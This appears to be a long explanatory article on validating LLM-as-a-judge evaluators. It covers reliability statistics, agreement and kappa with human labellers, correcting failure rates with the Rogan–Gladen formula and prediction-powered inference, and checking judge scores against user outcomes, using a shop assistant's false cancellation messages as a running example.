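A judge could also rely too much on the criterion and too little on the reply. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone, without the reply or the conversation. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had graded several models' answers on HealthBench and on the research questions of Sharma and colleagues. After the researchers adjusted for the unequal numbers of passes and failures, the classifier scored above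 chance (0.5) on both benchmarks, and in some cases above 0.8.

This result alone isn't evidence of a bad judge. Almost every reply is polite and few give an exact drug dose, so a classifier could also predict a perfect judge's verdicts better than chance.

Bagaria and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a model wrote one reply to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the reply stayed the same and the model reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's.

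These are poor results, but the judge was a small, older model. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the replies and the reversed criteria, and some of them may not have changed the correct verdict despite the researchers' checks. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators rejected 42 of 288 edits because they did not change the correct verdict.

The shop can try the second experiment without any labels by giving the judge the opposite criterion, "says an order is cancelled before the tool reports success", for conversations that contain a cancellation message. If the judge often passes the same reply under both criteria, it is failing to apply at least one of them.

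### Reliability statistics that describe the answers

The three label-free statistics that, as Zhu found, can't isolate a judge's errors come from educational testing. One of them, KR-20, measures how well the items on a test go together. For $K$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between them, its standardized form is

$$\frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1+(K-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. With an average correlation of 0.098 between items, the formula gives 0.52. The measured KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A team that read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would think the judge mediocre, but a perfect grader would score almost the same.

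KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. If the shop's assistant improved until nearly all its replies were good, KR-20 could fall even though the judge hadn't changed. Mistakes can also raise KR-20 when they cluster. The real judge's errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, and scattering the same errors at random lowered the average KR-20 to 0.47.

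For a grader that was always right, the other two statistics were still below 1, with the dependability index between 0.54 and 0.68 and Livingston–Lewis accuracy between 0.75 and 0.85. Neither is the probability that a pass/fail decision is correct, though a team might mistake them for it. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is the estimated chance that an answer's result matches the one it would get on a much larger set of similar checklist items, so it is below 1 even if the judge applies the actual items perfectly.

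Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on correct labels too, so that readers can see what a perfect grader would have scored. The same objection applies to fixed cut-offs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, but reliability also depends on how much the graded samples vary. Counting errors for each criterion is more useful. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite.

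### Screening judges without labels

A team without human labels can still screen out some bad judges. DeShong and colleagues did this for their dental coach, using 1,200 replies and seven qualities such as correctness, relevance and safety. They checked the raw scores for faults, compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, checked whether judges favoured related models, and tested whether the choice of coaching model depended on the judge.

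The raw scores revealed several problems. Thirty-five replies had reached the length limit, and nearly all of them contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. Four judges gave these replies much lower marks for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.979, compared with 0.992 for the other replies. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the rest. It also gave every reply in four of the six sets full marks for following instructions, so in those sets the score couldn't separate good replies from bad ones.

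Similarity to the commercial judges is weaker evidence. On six of the seven qualities, the researchers found no detectable difference between how well two local judges agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. But the commercial judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.34 to 0.58, so this was an easy standard to meet.

No judge met the researchers' criterion for favouritism. This doesn't contradict Ansari and colleagues, because the judges here scored replies one at a time and graded replies from smaller, specially trained related models rather than their own.

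DeShong and colleagues present the procedure as a way to choose which judges to show to experts, not to validate them. No dental hygiene expert has graded the replies yet. Claude wrote the training examples and reference answers, and no expert reviewed them, so all five judges could have rewarded the same clinical mistake.

### Ruling a judge out

How serious a failed test is depends on what the team wants to do with the scores:

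| Test result | Unsuitable for | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| R near zero | Any use of that criterion | Add the missing facts to the prompt |
| Same score for good and bad replies | Any use of that criterion | Rewrite the criterion or change the judge |
| Verdicts often change between runs | Blocking individual replies | Take a majority vote |
| Strong position bias | Comparing answers in one order | Run both orders |
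| Self-preference | Comparing products built on different models | Use judges from other families |

A judge that disagrees with other judges may be right, so disagreement is a reason to read the disputed replies but not to reject the judge.

A judge can pass all of these tests and still give wrong verdicts. Repeats and rewordings compare the judge only with itself, and edits cover only the failures that the team thought to create. Suppose the cancellation tool returns an error and the assistant replies, "I've asked the warehouse to stop your order." The supervisor counts this reply as a failure because it is misleading. The judge passes it on every run and after every rewording, because it doesn't literally say that the order is cancelled. The judge's $R$ can still be close to 1 if none of the edited conversations contained a reply like this. The shop will discover the mistake only by comparing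 the judge's verdicts with the supervisor's on real conversations.

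## Measuring agreement with people and correcting the failure rate

The supervisor fails the reply "I've asked the warehouse to stop your order", but the judge passes it. The team needs a set of real replies graded by both to find out how often they disagree. The team can also use those grades to correct the failure rate it gets from the judge on thousands of replies that nobody has read.

### Collecting the labels

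The supervisor should have the order system open while labeling each reply, to catch anything missing from the judge's prompt. They should label the reply before seeing the judge's verdict, so that a plausible explanation from the judge can't influence the label.

A larger company may need several labellers, and hamel.dev advises them to label the same replies separately and measure their agreement before discussing the differences. In the discussion, they should identify the part of the rubric that caused each disagreement and write a new rule or example, then relabel the affected replies. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason.

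The same guide suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, divided into three sets:

| Set | Share of examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may go into the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Comparing verdicts with labels while improving the prompt |
| Test | 40–45% | One final check |

The team needs a separate test set because some prompts will do well by luck if it tries many. Suppose it writes 20 prompts that would each catch 75% of failures in the long run, and tries them on the same 40 failures. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the best one would typically catch about 35 of the 40, or 88%, but it would still catch only 75% of new failures on average. Automatic prompt tuning, in which a program tries hundreds of wordings, increases this risk. hamel.dev recommends reading some disagreements by hand first, since better wording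 can't correct a wrong label or supply a missing tool result.

How precisely the true positive rate can be estimated depends on the number of failures in the test set, not on its total size. The table shows the 95% interval for this rate when a judge catches three-quarters of the failures.

| Failures in the test set | Caught | Plausible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% |
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% |
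| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |
| 200 | 150 | 69–80% |

If 20% of cancellation messages are false, a random sample of 200 contains about 40 failures, but only about 17 end up in the test set. hamel.dev suggests 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the development and test sets. The shop could find extra failures among complaints from customers whose "cancelled" orders arrived anyway. It shouldn't look for them among replies the judge has flagged, because that would leave out the failures the judge misses and make its true positive rate look too high.

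Obvious invented failures are also a poor substitute for real replies when testing a judge. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a study of a first-aid assistant, mixed 45 control answers with the real ones. Some controls were good reference answers, and others were unhelpful or contained a dangerous instruction. Four judges scored all 45 in the correct range. On the real answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, although their scores were nearly always within one point.

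### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

Suppose the shop's team has a labelled test set of 200 randomly chosen replies that say or imply that an order is cancelled. The supervisor fails 40 of them. The judge flags 30 of those 40 and 16 of the 160 good replies.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor fails | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Supervisor passes | 16 | 144 | 160 |
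| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The judge and the supervisor agree on 174 of the 200 replies, or 87%, but a judge that passed every reply would still agree with the supervisor 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The supervisor fails 20% of the replies and the judge flags 23%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the replies and both would pass 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6%, for a chance agreement of 66.2%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

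$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.870 - 0.662}{1 - 0.662} = 0.62$$

For the judge that passes everything, agreement and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake, missed failures and false alarms, which may have very different consequences. The first judge catches 30 of the 40 failures, a true positive rate of 75%, and passes 144 of the 160 good replies, a true negative rate of 90%. Another judge might flag 14 of the 40 failures and none of the good replies. It would also agree with the supervisor 87% of the time, but it would miss 26 false cancellations instead of 10. Kappa differs between the two judges (0.62 for the first and 0.46 for the second), but the shop can't tell from it which mistakes either one makes.

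Kappa also changes with the failure rate, even if the judge's two error rates stay the same:

| Failure rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 87.0% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 89.3% | 0.36 |

If the shop improves its assistant, the judge's agreement with the supervisor will rise and its kappa will fall, although the judge hasn't changed. This makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, pairs of judges agreed more than 90% of the time on whether research plans raised ethical issues, but their kappa was below 0.25 because almost all the plans were ethically sound.

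hamel.dev recommends tracking the true positive and true negative rates and choosing targets for them based on what each mistake costs. For false cancellations, the shop would probably accept more false alarms to catch more than 75% of the failures.

### How closely people agree with each other

A judge's kappa of 0.62 might be disappointing if two supervisors would reach 0.90 with each other, but not if they would reach only 0.60. Studies of judges therefore often report agreement between people as a ceiling.

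*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law tasks, with criteria written by professionals. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three LLM judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The figures for judges are averages over the two experts.

| Grader | Kappa with an expert | Macro F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
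| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, slightly more on one measure and slightly less on the other. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it was cheaper.

A judge can agree with human experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If two experts each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no items, they agree 82% of the time, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A judge may exceed the human figure because it makes fewer mistakes than individual experts or because it shares some of their mistakes.

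The experts agreed more on the criteria than on whether an answer met them. When an independent expert reviewed the finished rubrics, agreement that the criteria were valid was 93.9%. Akyürek and colleagues also report higher macro F1 scores than HealthBench, both between judges and experts and between experts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians applying HealthBench's shared criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so a judge that differs from one physician on a fifth of those items may do as well as a second physician.

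On the legal benchmark *LexRubric*, three experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79% of the criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. The experts in *PRBench* had the same kappa with each other, but that figure doesn't set an upper limit on agreement for *LexRubric*, which has different questions, criteria and failure rates.

The judges in the co-scientist study agreed much less with the experts because they were stricter. They agreed with nearly all of the experts' "unmet" verdicts but only 22% to 49% of the "met" verdicts. The published rates imply that the experts, by majority vote, passed about 84% of the criteria on the trained model's plans, while GPT-5-Thinking passed about 25%.

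Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The study's automated grading marked a criterion as failed if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. A judge that correctly follows strict instructions will disagree with lenient people, so a team should check that both use the same standard before attributing the disagreement to the model.

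Judging which of two research ideas is better is harder still. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude had written. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% for the preferences they felt strongly about. The benchmark contains only strong preferences in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement is 77% on those 92 pairs, and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

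The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both rank near the top of general agent benchmarks. The margin of error on 92 pairs is about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

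The 77% comes from pairs that the researchers selected for clear preferences, so it would be too high a ceiling for ordinary proposals. It may also be too low for careful reviewers. A reader of *TASTE*'s announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the people and the models needed more time to form a considered opinion.

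### Judges that agree with one another

Human labels are expensive, so a team might run several judges instead and trust the verdicts they agree on. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether agreement between judges is evidence of agreement with people. Five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

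| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, which are more subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level. On the task quality rubric, which covered constraints that a rater could verify, it was 88%. The judges, people and answers were the same for all three rubrics, so the difference comes from the content of the rubrics.

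Judges can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the correct answer, such as similar training data. Averaging their scores removes the mistakes peculiar to each judge but leaves the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by comparing the average of one to five judges with the average of two people, and did the same for a third person. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation (converted from the angles they report) rose from about 0.25 with one judge to 0.38 with five, while the third person's was 0.43. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40.

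The evidence that more judges can't match a person is much weaker for hallucinations. The extrapolated limit is about 0.43 and the third person's correlation is 0.44, which is a very small difference for an extrapolation from five judges. For task quality, two judges were enough to match the third person.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply to other products. Judges agreed with each other much more than with people in Bengali, but there was almost no gap in Telugu, and the study had only one verifiable rubric. The pattern was stronger in a separate set of medical answers, where judges choosing the better of two answers had a kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. Giving the judge examples of answers that people had already rated helped somewhat, but the researchers tested this on only one model family.

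The rankings in *LexRubric* also show closer agreement among judges than between judges and people. Three alternative judges put at least 98% of model pairs in the same order as the main judge, while the legal experts did so for 90% on average. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the judges ranked 18 models, including four very weak ones that are easy to place, and the experts ranked only six. Still, the agreement among judges shows only that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of judge, so the evidence that it matches expert opinion is the 90% figure.

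A second judge is more useful to the shop when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees. The supervisor can read the replies on which the two differ, and can also check a random sample of the replies both pass for mistakes the judges share.

### When people disagree

Comparing a judge's agreement with a person's is fair only if both are measured against the same target. The average of several raters' scores is less noisy than one rater's scores, so it is easier to agree with. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues' judges had a correlation of 0.418 with individual people, below the 0.474 between people. Their correlation with the average of all three people was 0.519, which would make the judges seem to outperform humans.

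*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on risks in robotics, has this kind of mismatch. Two experts scored 400 responses separately and then settled their differences. It compares the judges with the settled labels, but the experts with each other's original scores, which probably favours the judges. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares both judges and individual reviewers of research proposals with the whole panel. This gives the reviewers an unfair advantage if the panel's score includes their own.

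*The alternative annotator test for LLM-as-a-judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three annotators and leaves out one at a time. For each item, it checks whether the judge or the left-out person is closer to the remaining annotators. Because the judge is cheaper, it may do slightly worse, by a margin chosen in advance. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators.

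The shop could run this test by asking two colleagues to label 100 of the supervisor's replies. But passing would mean only that the judge agrees with the annotators about as well as one of them agrees with the others. If all three people labelled without opening the order system, a judge that misses the same errors they do could pass easily. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators barely agree with each other.

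Low agreement among people can mean different things, depending on its cause. Sometimes each person's rating is a noisy version of a shared opinion, and averaging ratings from more people helps. *TasteBench*, a benchmark of food tasting with more than 21,000 human evaluations, is an extreme case. Individual tasters agreed only slightly better than chance (0.077 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the panel's average rankings were stable, with a reliability of 0.825.

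In other cases, more than one rating is reasonable, as with the reply "We're cancelling order 1042 now" after a tool error. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. If the supervisor has to choose one reading, a judge that chooses the other appears wrong.

Suppose the supervisor rechecks the 40 failures with "maybe" as an option and marks 12 of them that way. The judge had flagged four of those 12 and passed eight. It caught 26 of the 28 clear failures, or 93%, compared with 75% of all 40. Changing the judge wouldn't solve this problem, so the shop has to decide whether it wants its assistant to say such things, write the answer into the criterion and relabel the 12 replies.

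Discussion helps show why people disagree. In the *TASTE* discussions, some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which a second reading can fix. Others were about how well a technique would work, and a team can only record those as disagreements.

### Correcting the failure rate

Once the shop knows its judge's error rates, it can correct the failure rate on its dashboard. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard solution in 1978.

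Let $p$ be the true failure rate. Each reply the judge flags is either a real failure or a good reply flagged by mistake.

$$\text{flagged share} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives

$$\text{flagged share} + \text{TNR} - 1 = p\,(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

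The judge flagged 23% of the replies in the test set. The formula corrects this to (0.23 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%, which is the rate the supervisor counted.

Suppose the judge then grades 2,000 replies from the current version of the assistant and 2,000 from a new one, and flags 23% of the first group and 16.5% of the second. For the new version, the formula gives 0.065 / 0.65, or 10%. The estimated failure rate has halved from 20%, while the flagged share has fallen by only a little more than a quarter. The flagged share falls more slowly because it includes false alarms, and this judge would flag 10% of replies even if the assistant never made another false announcement.

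The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. The test set had 40 failures and 160 good replies, so the true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, and the true negative rate from 84% to 94%. In the table, only one rate changes at a time.

| TPR | TNR | Old version | New version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| 60% | 90% | 26.0% | 13.0% | 13.0 |
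| 86% | 90% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 8.6 |
| 75% | 84% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 11.0 |
| 75% | 94% | 24.6% | 15.2% | 9.4 |

The new version's failure rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 17% when all sources of sampling error are combined. Most of that uncertainty comes from the true negative rate, because most replies are good and a small change in the false-alarm rate (one minus the true negative rate) affects all of them. The improvement is more certain, at about 6 to 14 percentage points, because the same false-alarm rate applies to both versions and mostly cancels. The true positive rate matters more for this estimate, so labelling more than 40 failures would narrow the range.

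A weak judge makes the correction less precise. The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so with the shop's judge, an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the failure rate. With a judge as strict as GPT-5-Thinking was in the co-scientist study, the same error would become about four points. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, the judge flags good and bad replies equally often and no correction is possible.

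The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the judge flagged only 8% of the replies, the estimated failure rate would be −3%. A slightly negative result may be due to chance when failures are rare, but a clearly negative one means that at least one of the error rates is wrong.

### When the error rates change

The calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions of the assistant, which can easily be false. Suppose the new version announces false cancellations just as often as the old one, but more of them have the form "I've asked the warehouse to stop your order", which the judge tends to miss. If the judge's true positive rate falls from 75% to 42.5%, it will flag 0.20 × 0.425 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 16.5% of the replies. That is the same share that seemed to show that the failure rate had halved, but here the failure rate is still 20%.

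A judge's true positive rate can vary widely between types of failure. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested judges on responses that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol caught only one of the ten harmful responses that Jev, a safety classifier, had confidently passed, but eight of the nine that Jev was unsure about. Both groups are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's overall true positive rate would therefore depend on how many failures of each kind the sample contained.

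The false-alarm rate can change too. An assistant that starts explaining cancellations in more detail may trigger more false alarms without making more mistakes. A new judge model or prompt can change both rates, so the team should run any new judge on the labelled test set before using the correction again. The test set contains only old replies, so the team can detect a change in the assistant's replies only by labelling some from the new version.

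### Combining new labels with the judge's verdicts

If the team is going to label new replies anyway, it can use prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the failure rate that people find in a random labelled sample, then uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for any way in which that sample is unusual:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{people}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{all}} - \text{judge}_{\text{labelled}})$$

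Here "people" is the share of replies that people fail, "judge" is the share that the judge flags, and $\lambda$ sets the judge's weight.

Suppose the supervisor labels a random sample of 200 of the new version's 2,000 replies and fails 23, or 11.5%. The judge flags 36 of the same 200, or 18%, but only 16.5% of all 2,000. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 11.5%. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which gives an estimate of 11.5 + (16.5 − 18.0), or 10%.

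This method doesn't need the old error rates, because the labels come from the new version. If the judge is consistently too strict, it is too strict on both the labelled sample and the full set, so the error cancels out.

However, the judge's verdicts can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge caught 17 of the 23 failures and raised 19 false alarms. With $\lambda$ at 1, the margin of error is about 5.1 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 from the supervisor's 200 labels alone. A later version of the method chooses $\lambda$ from the data to minimize the error. Here $\lambda$ would be about 0.4, giving an estimate of 10.9% with a margin of 3.8 points. The supervisor would need about 265 labels to get the same precision without the judge, so this judge's 2,000 verdicts save about 65 labels, and a more accurate judge would save more.

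For a single failure rate, the 200 new labels alone are more precise than the correction based on the old test set, which gave a margin of about seven points. For the difference between two versions, the correction is more precise if the error rates are the same. Its margin is about 4.4 points, compared with about seven from labelling 200 new replies from each version and ignoring the judge.

The shop could therefore use the correction for weekly tracking while its assistant and judge stay the same. If the assistant's wording changes, the shop should label a new random sample before reporting an improvement. If the supervisor has time to read only 50 replies, those labels won't measure the failure rate well, but they may reveal a new kind of false announcement that the judge misses.

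## Checking scores against what users experience

Even a judge that always agrees with the supervisor could be wrong about what helps customers, because the supervisor could be wrong. A reply can be true, polite and consistent with the shop's policy but still leave the customer unsure what to do next. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) describes close agreement with human raters as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to benefit users. A team can learn more by comparing the judge's scores with what happens to users afterwards.

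### What each outcome distorts

The shop could use several outcomes, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Outcome | At the shop | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The shop's records show the order as cancelled | The right answer is sometimes that the order can't be cancelled |
| Return visits | The customer writes again about the same order within a week | A customer who gives up doesn't write again |
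| Complaints | The customer complains to staff | Many unhappy customers never complain, and some notice the problem late |
| Ratings | The customer says whether the problem is solved | Few customers answer, and they can't report mistakes they haven't noticed |
| Randomised A/B test | Two groups of customers get different versions of the assistant | Small effects take many customers to detect |

Whether a return visit is a good sign depends on the product. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant, counts return visits, a long time on the page and scrolling to the end of the response as successes. At a support desk, a customer who comes back the next day probably still has the problem, and one who spends four minutes on a short reply may not understand it. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a long session can mean either immersion or confusion, and that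 retention figures arrive too late to guide quick changes.

Users can give high ratings to false text. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. The highest-rated kind averaged 3.63 out of 5, even though the model writing it was given neither the viewer's history nor the recommender's reasons and had to invent both. The lowest-rated kind averaged 3.12 and was usually a single sentence based on the recommender's actual reason. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people and LLM judges. Participants were rating recommendations meant for someone else, so the intended viewer might have spotted more of the inventions.

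Ratings also leave out everyone who doesn't respond. Suppose the shop asks 1,000 customers whether their problem is solved, and 80 of the 100 who answer say yes. If half of the other 900 would have said yes, the rate for all 1,000 is 53%, not 80%.

A randomised A/B test assigns users to versions by chance, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. This makes it the best evidence that a change caused a difference in an outcome, though the outcome measured may be a poor choice. Netflix tested its judge-approved explanations on tens of millions of members for five weeks. Members who saw them shifted their viewing towards unfamiliar titles by 0.2% compared with members who saw no explanations, and sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%. The explanations seem to have helped a little. But no group received lower-scoring explanations, so the test can't show whether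 a higher judge score means a more useful explanation.

### MyScholarQA and its users

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared a full set of automatic metrics with the reactions of real users. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that answers a researcher's question with a long report on the scientific literature, tailored to that researcher. The user first picks some papers, and a language model uses them to infer a profile, including what the user knows and how they write. When the user asks a question, the tool suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. The user accepts, edits or rejects these suggestions, and the tool then writes the report.

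The researchers first tested MyScholarQA without users. They took questions from an existing benchmark and paired each with papers by a computer scientist, who stood in for the person asking. They calculated 16 metrics, most of them with an LLM judge. About 97% of the statements in MyScholarQA's profiles were consistent with the papers they cited, and the judge preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. Its reports beat those of five other tools on three of five measures.

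Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each. The participants all used similar tools already, and they brought five papers and three questions of their own. They thought aloud while they corrected their profiles, chose among the suggestions and rated the reports. They were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. When Balepur and colleagues sorted the participants' reasons for dissatisfaction with the other 27%, they found nine common kinds of error that the study's metrics had missed.

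One error was overclaiming, in which a profile presents something as true of a researcher's work in general when it applies to only some of their papers. The accuracy metric checked whether a statement contradicted the papers it cited, so a statement about one paper could pass and still misdescribe the researcher. Another error was a suggestion so narrow that it would have removed useful material from the report, which was the most common complaint about suggestions (44%). The most common complaint about reports was that the text was too vague to be informative (38%).

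A fourth error, suggestions that drifted away from the question, was partly visible in the metrics. In the test with invented users, personalised suggestions contradicted the question 16% to 28% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 11% for generic ones. Contradicting a question differs slightly from drifting away from it, but a team that read those suggestions might have found the problem before the interviews.

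The researchers also tested whether LLM judges could detect the errors once people had named them. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them similar in style. Four judges received a definition of the error, six examples and the material the user had seen, then predicted whether the user would be satisfied. Users liked two-thirds of the outputs, so always answering "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time, and no judge did significantly better than that.

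The judges' verdicts may still have contained some information. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and passed 70% of the liked ones would also be right 67% of the time, but would be better than chance at finding outputs worth reading. The tests for individual errors were probably small too, since users rejected only about 280 outputs in all. Even so, a team couldn't have used these judges in place of the interviews.

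The study covers one tool and one academic field. Balepur and colleagues used judges without special training, and acknowledge that a better prompt or a model trained on more feedback might do better. The interviews recorded only first reactions, so they can't show whether a report later saved anyone time. One participant avoided complex suggestions until the tool had gotten the basics right, so users may reject a suggestion because they don't yet trust the tool. The researchers recommend longer studies and measures of actual use, such as time taken and citations opened. Such studies are rare, and only two of 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 language-technology conference had tested their methods with real end users.

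### Predicting the winners of A/B tests

Because A/B tests are slow, some companies sell predictions of their results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports six weeks of experiments at one such company, Squoosh. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw screenshots of the original and changed versions of a web page and voted on which had won a real test. It voted 16 to 20 times per test, with the images shown in both orders. For the main experiments, the company set its hypotheses and rules for success in advance.

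A judge can look accurate on this task by always choosing the changed page. That rule would be right for 257 of the 337 tests (76%) in the catalogue that Dooskin used, and for about 75% to 85% of tests in such catalogues generally. The rates are high because teams test changes they expect to work, and the people who compile catalogues like to include successes. At companies that run many tests, only about 10% to 20% of changes win, so the rule would usually be wrong there.

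The judge agreed with the outcomes of 330 tests only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.141), and 44% of the recorded winners came from tests whose results were not statistically significant. On the tests with significant results, kappa was 0.108 (95% interval −0.049 to 0.264), so the judge may have done no better than chance. Dooskin suggests that the judge did better on the unreliable results because it and the catalogue's authors shared beliefs about good design. That is possible, but the difference between 0.141 and 0.108 is too small to show it.

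One result survived the company's checks. When the judge gave a prediction only if at least 80% of its votes went to the same page, it gave one for 49% of the tests. On those with significant outcomes, kappa rose to 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. But this was the best of four thresholds Dooskin examined, so the figure is probably too high.

The company then tested a stricter rule, requiring unanimous votes, on 109 tests it had set aside. The judge made a call on 33 of them and got 25 right, or 76%. Always choosing the changed page would have got 31 right, or 94%. The judge chose the original page six times, each time wrongly, and missed both tests that the original had won. Kappa was −0.100. Dooskin calls the result inconclusive because confirming the judge's skill would have taken about 140 calls. The result also provides little evidence about the 80% rule, which the company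 didn't test on these cases.

Human experts did no better. Fifteen practitioners judged 50 tests, including 25 that the original page had won, and were right 48.5% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.53. A judge trained to match these experts could agree with them fairly well and still be useless for predicting what customers do.

Dooskin's company sells the judge, although the paper reports mostly negative results. Predicting customers' behaviour from two screenshots is much harder than deciding whether an assistant answered a question, so the judge's failure doesn't mean that judges of conversations will fail too.

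### Evidence that scores can track outcomes

Sun and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, developed a way to estimate satisfaction without asking a model for a written verdict. Their method, BoRP, gives a language model two copies of a grading prompt for the same conversation, one ending in a score of 5 and the other in a score of 1. It then subtracts the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers:

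$$v = h(\text{prompt ending in 5}) - h(\text{prompt ending in 1})$$

Both copies contain the same conversation, so the subtraction removes much of what relates only to its topic. A simple regression then converts $v$ into a score from 1 to 5. On 700 real conversations, the scores agreed with human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, a leading general model. (Alpha is read like kappa, but larger differences count against it more.)

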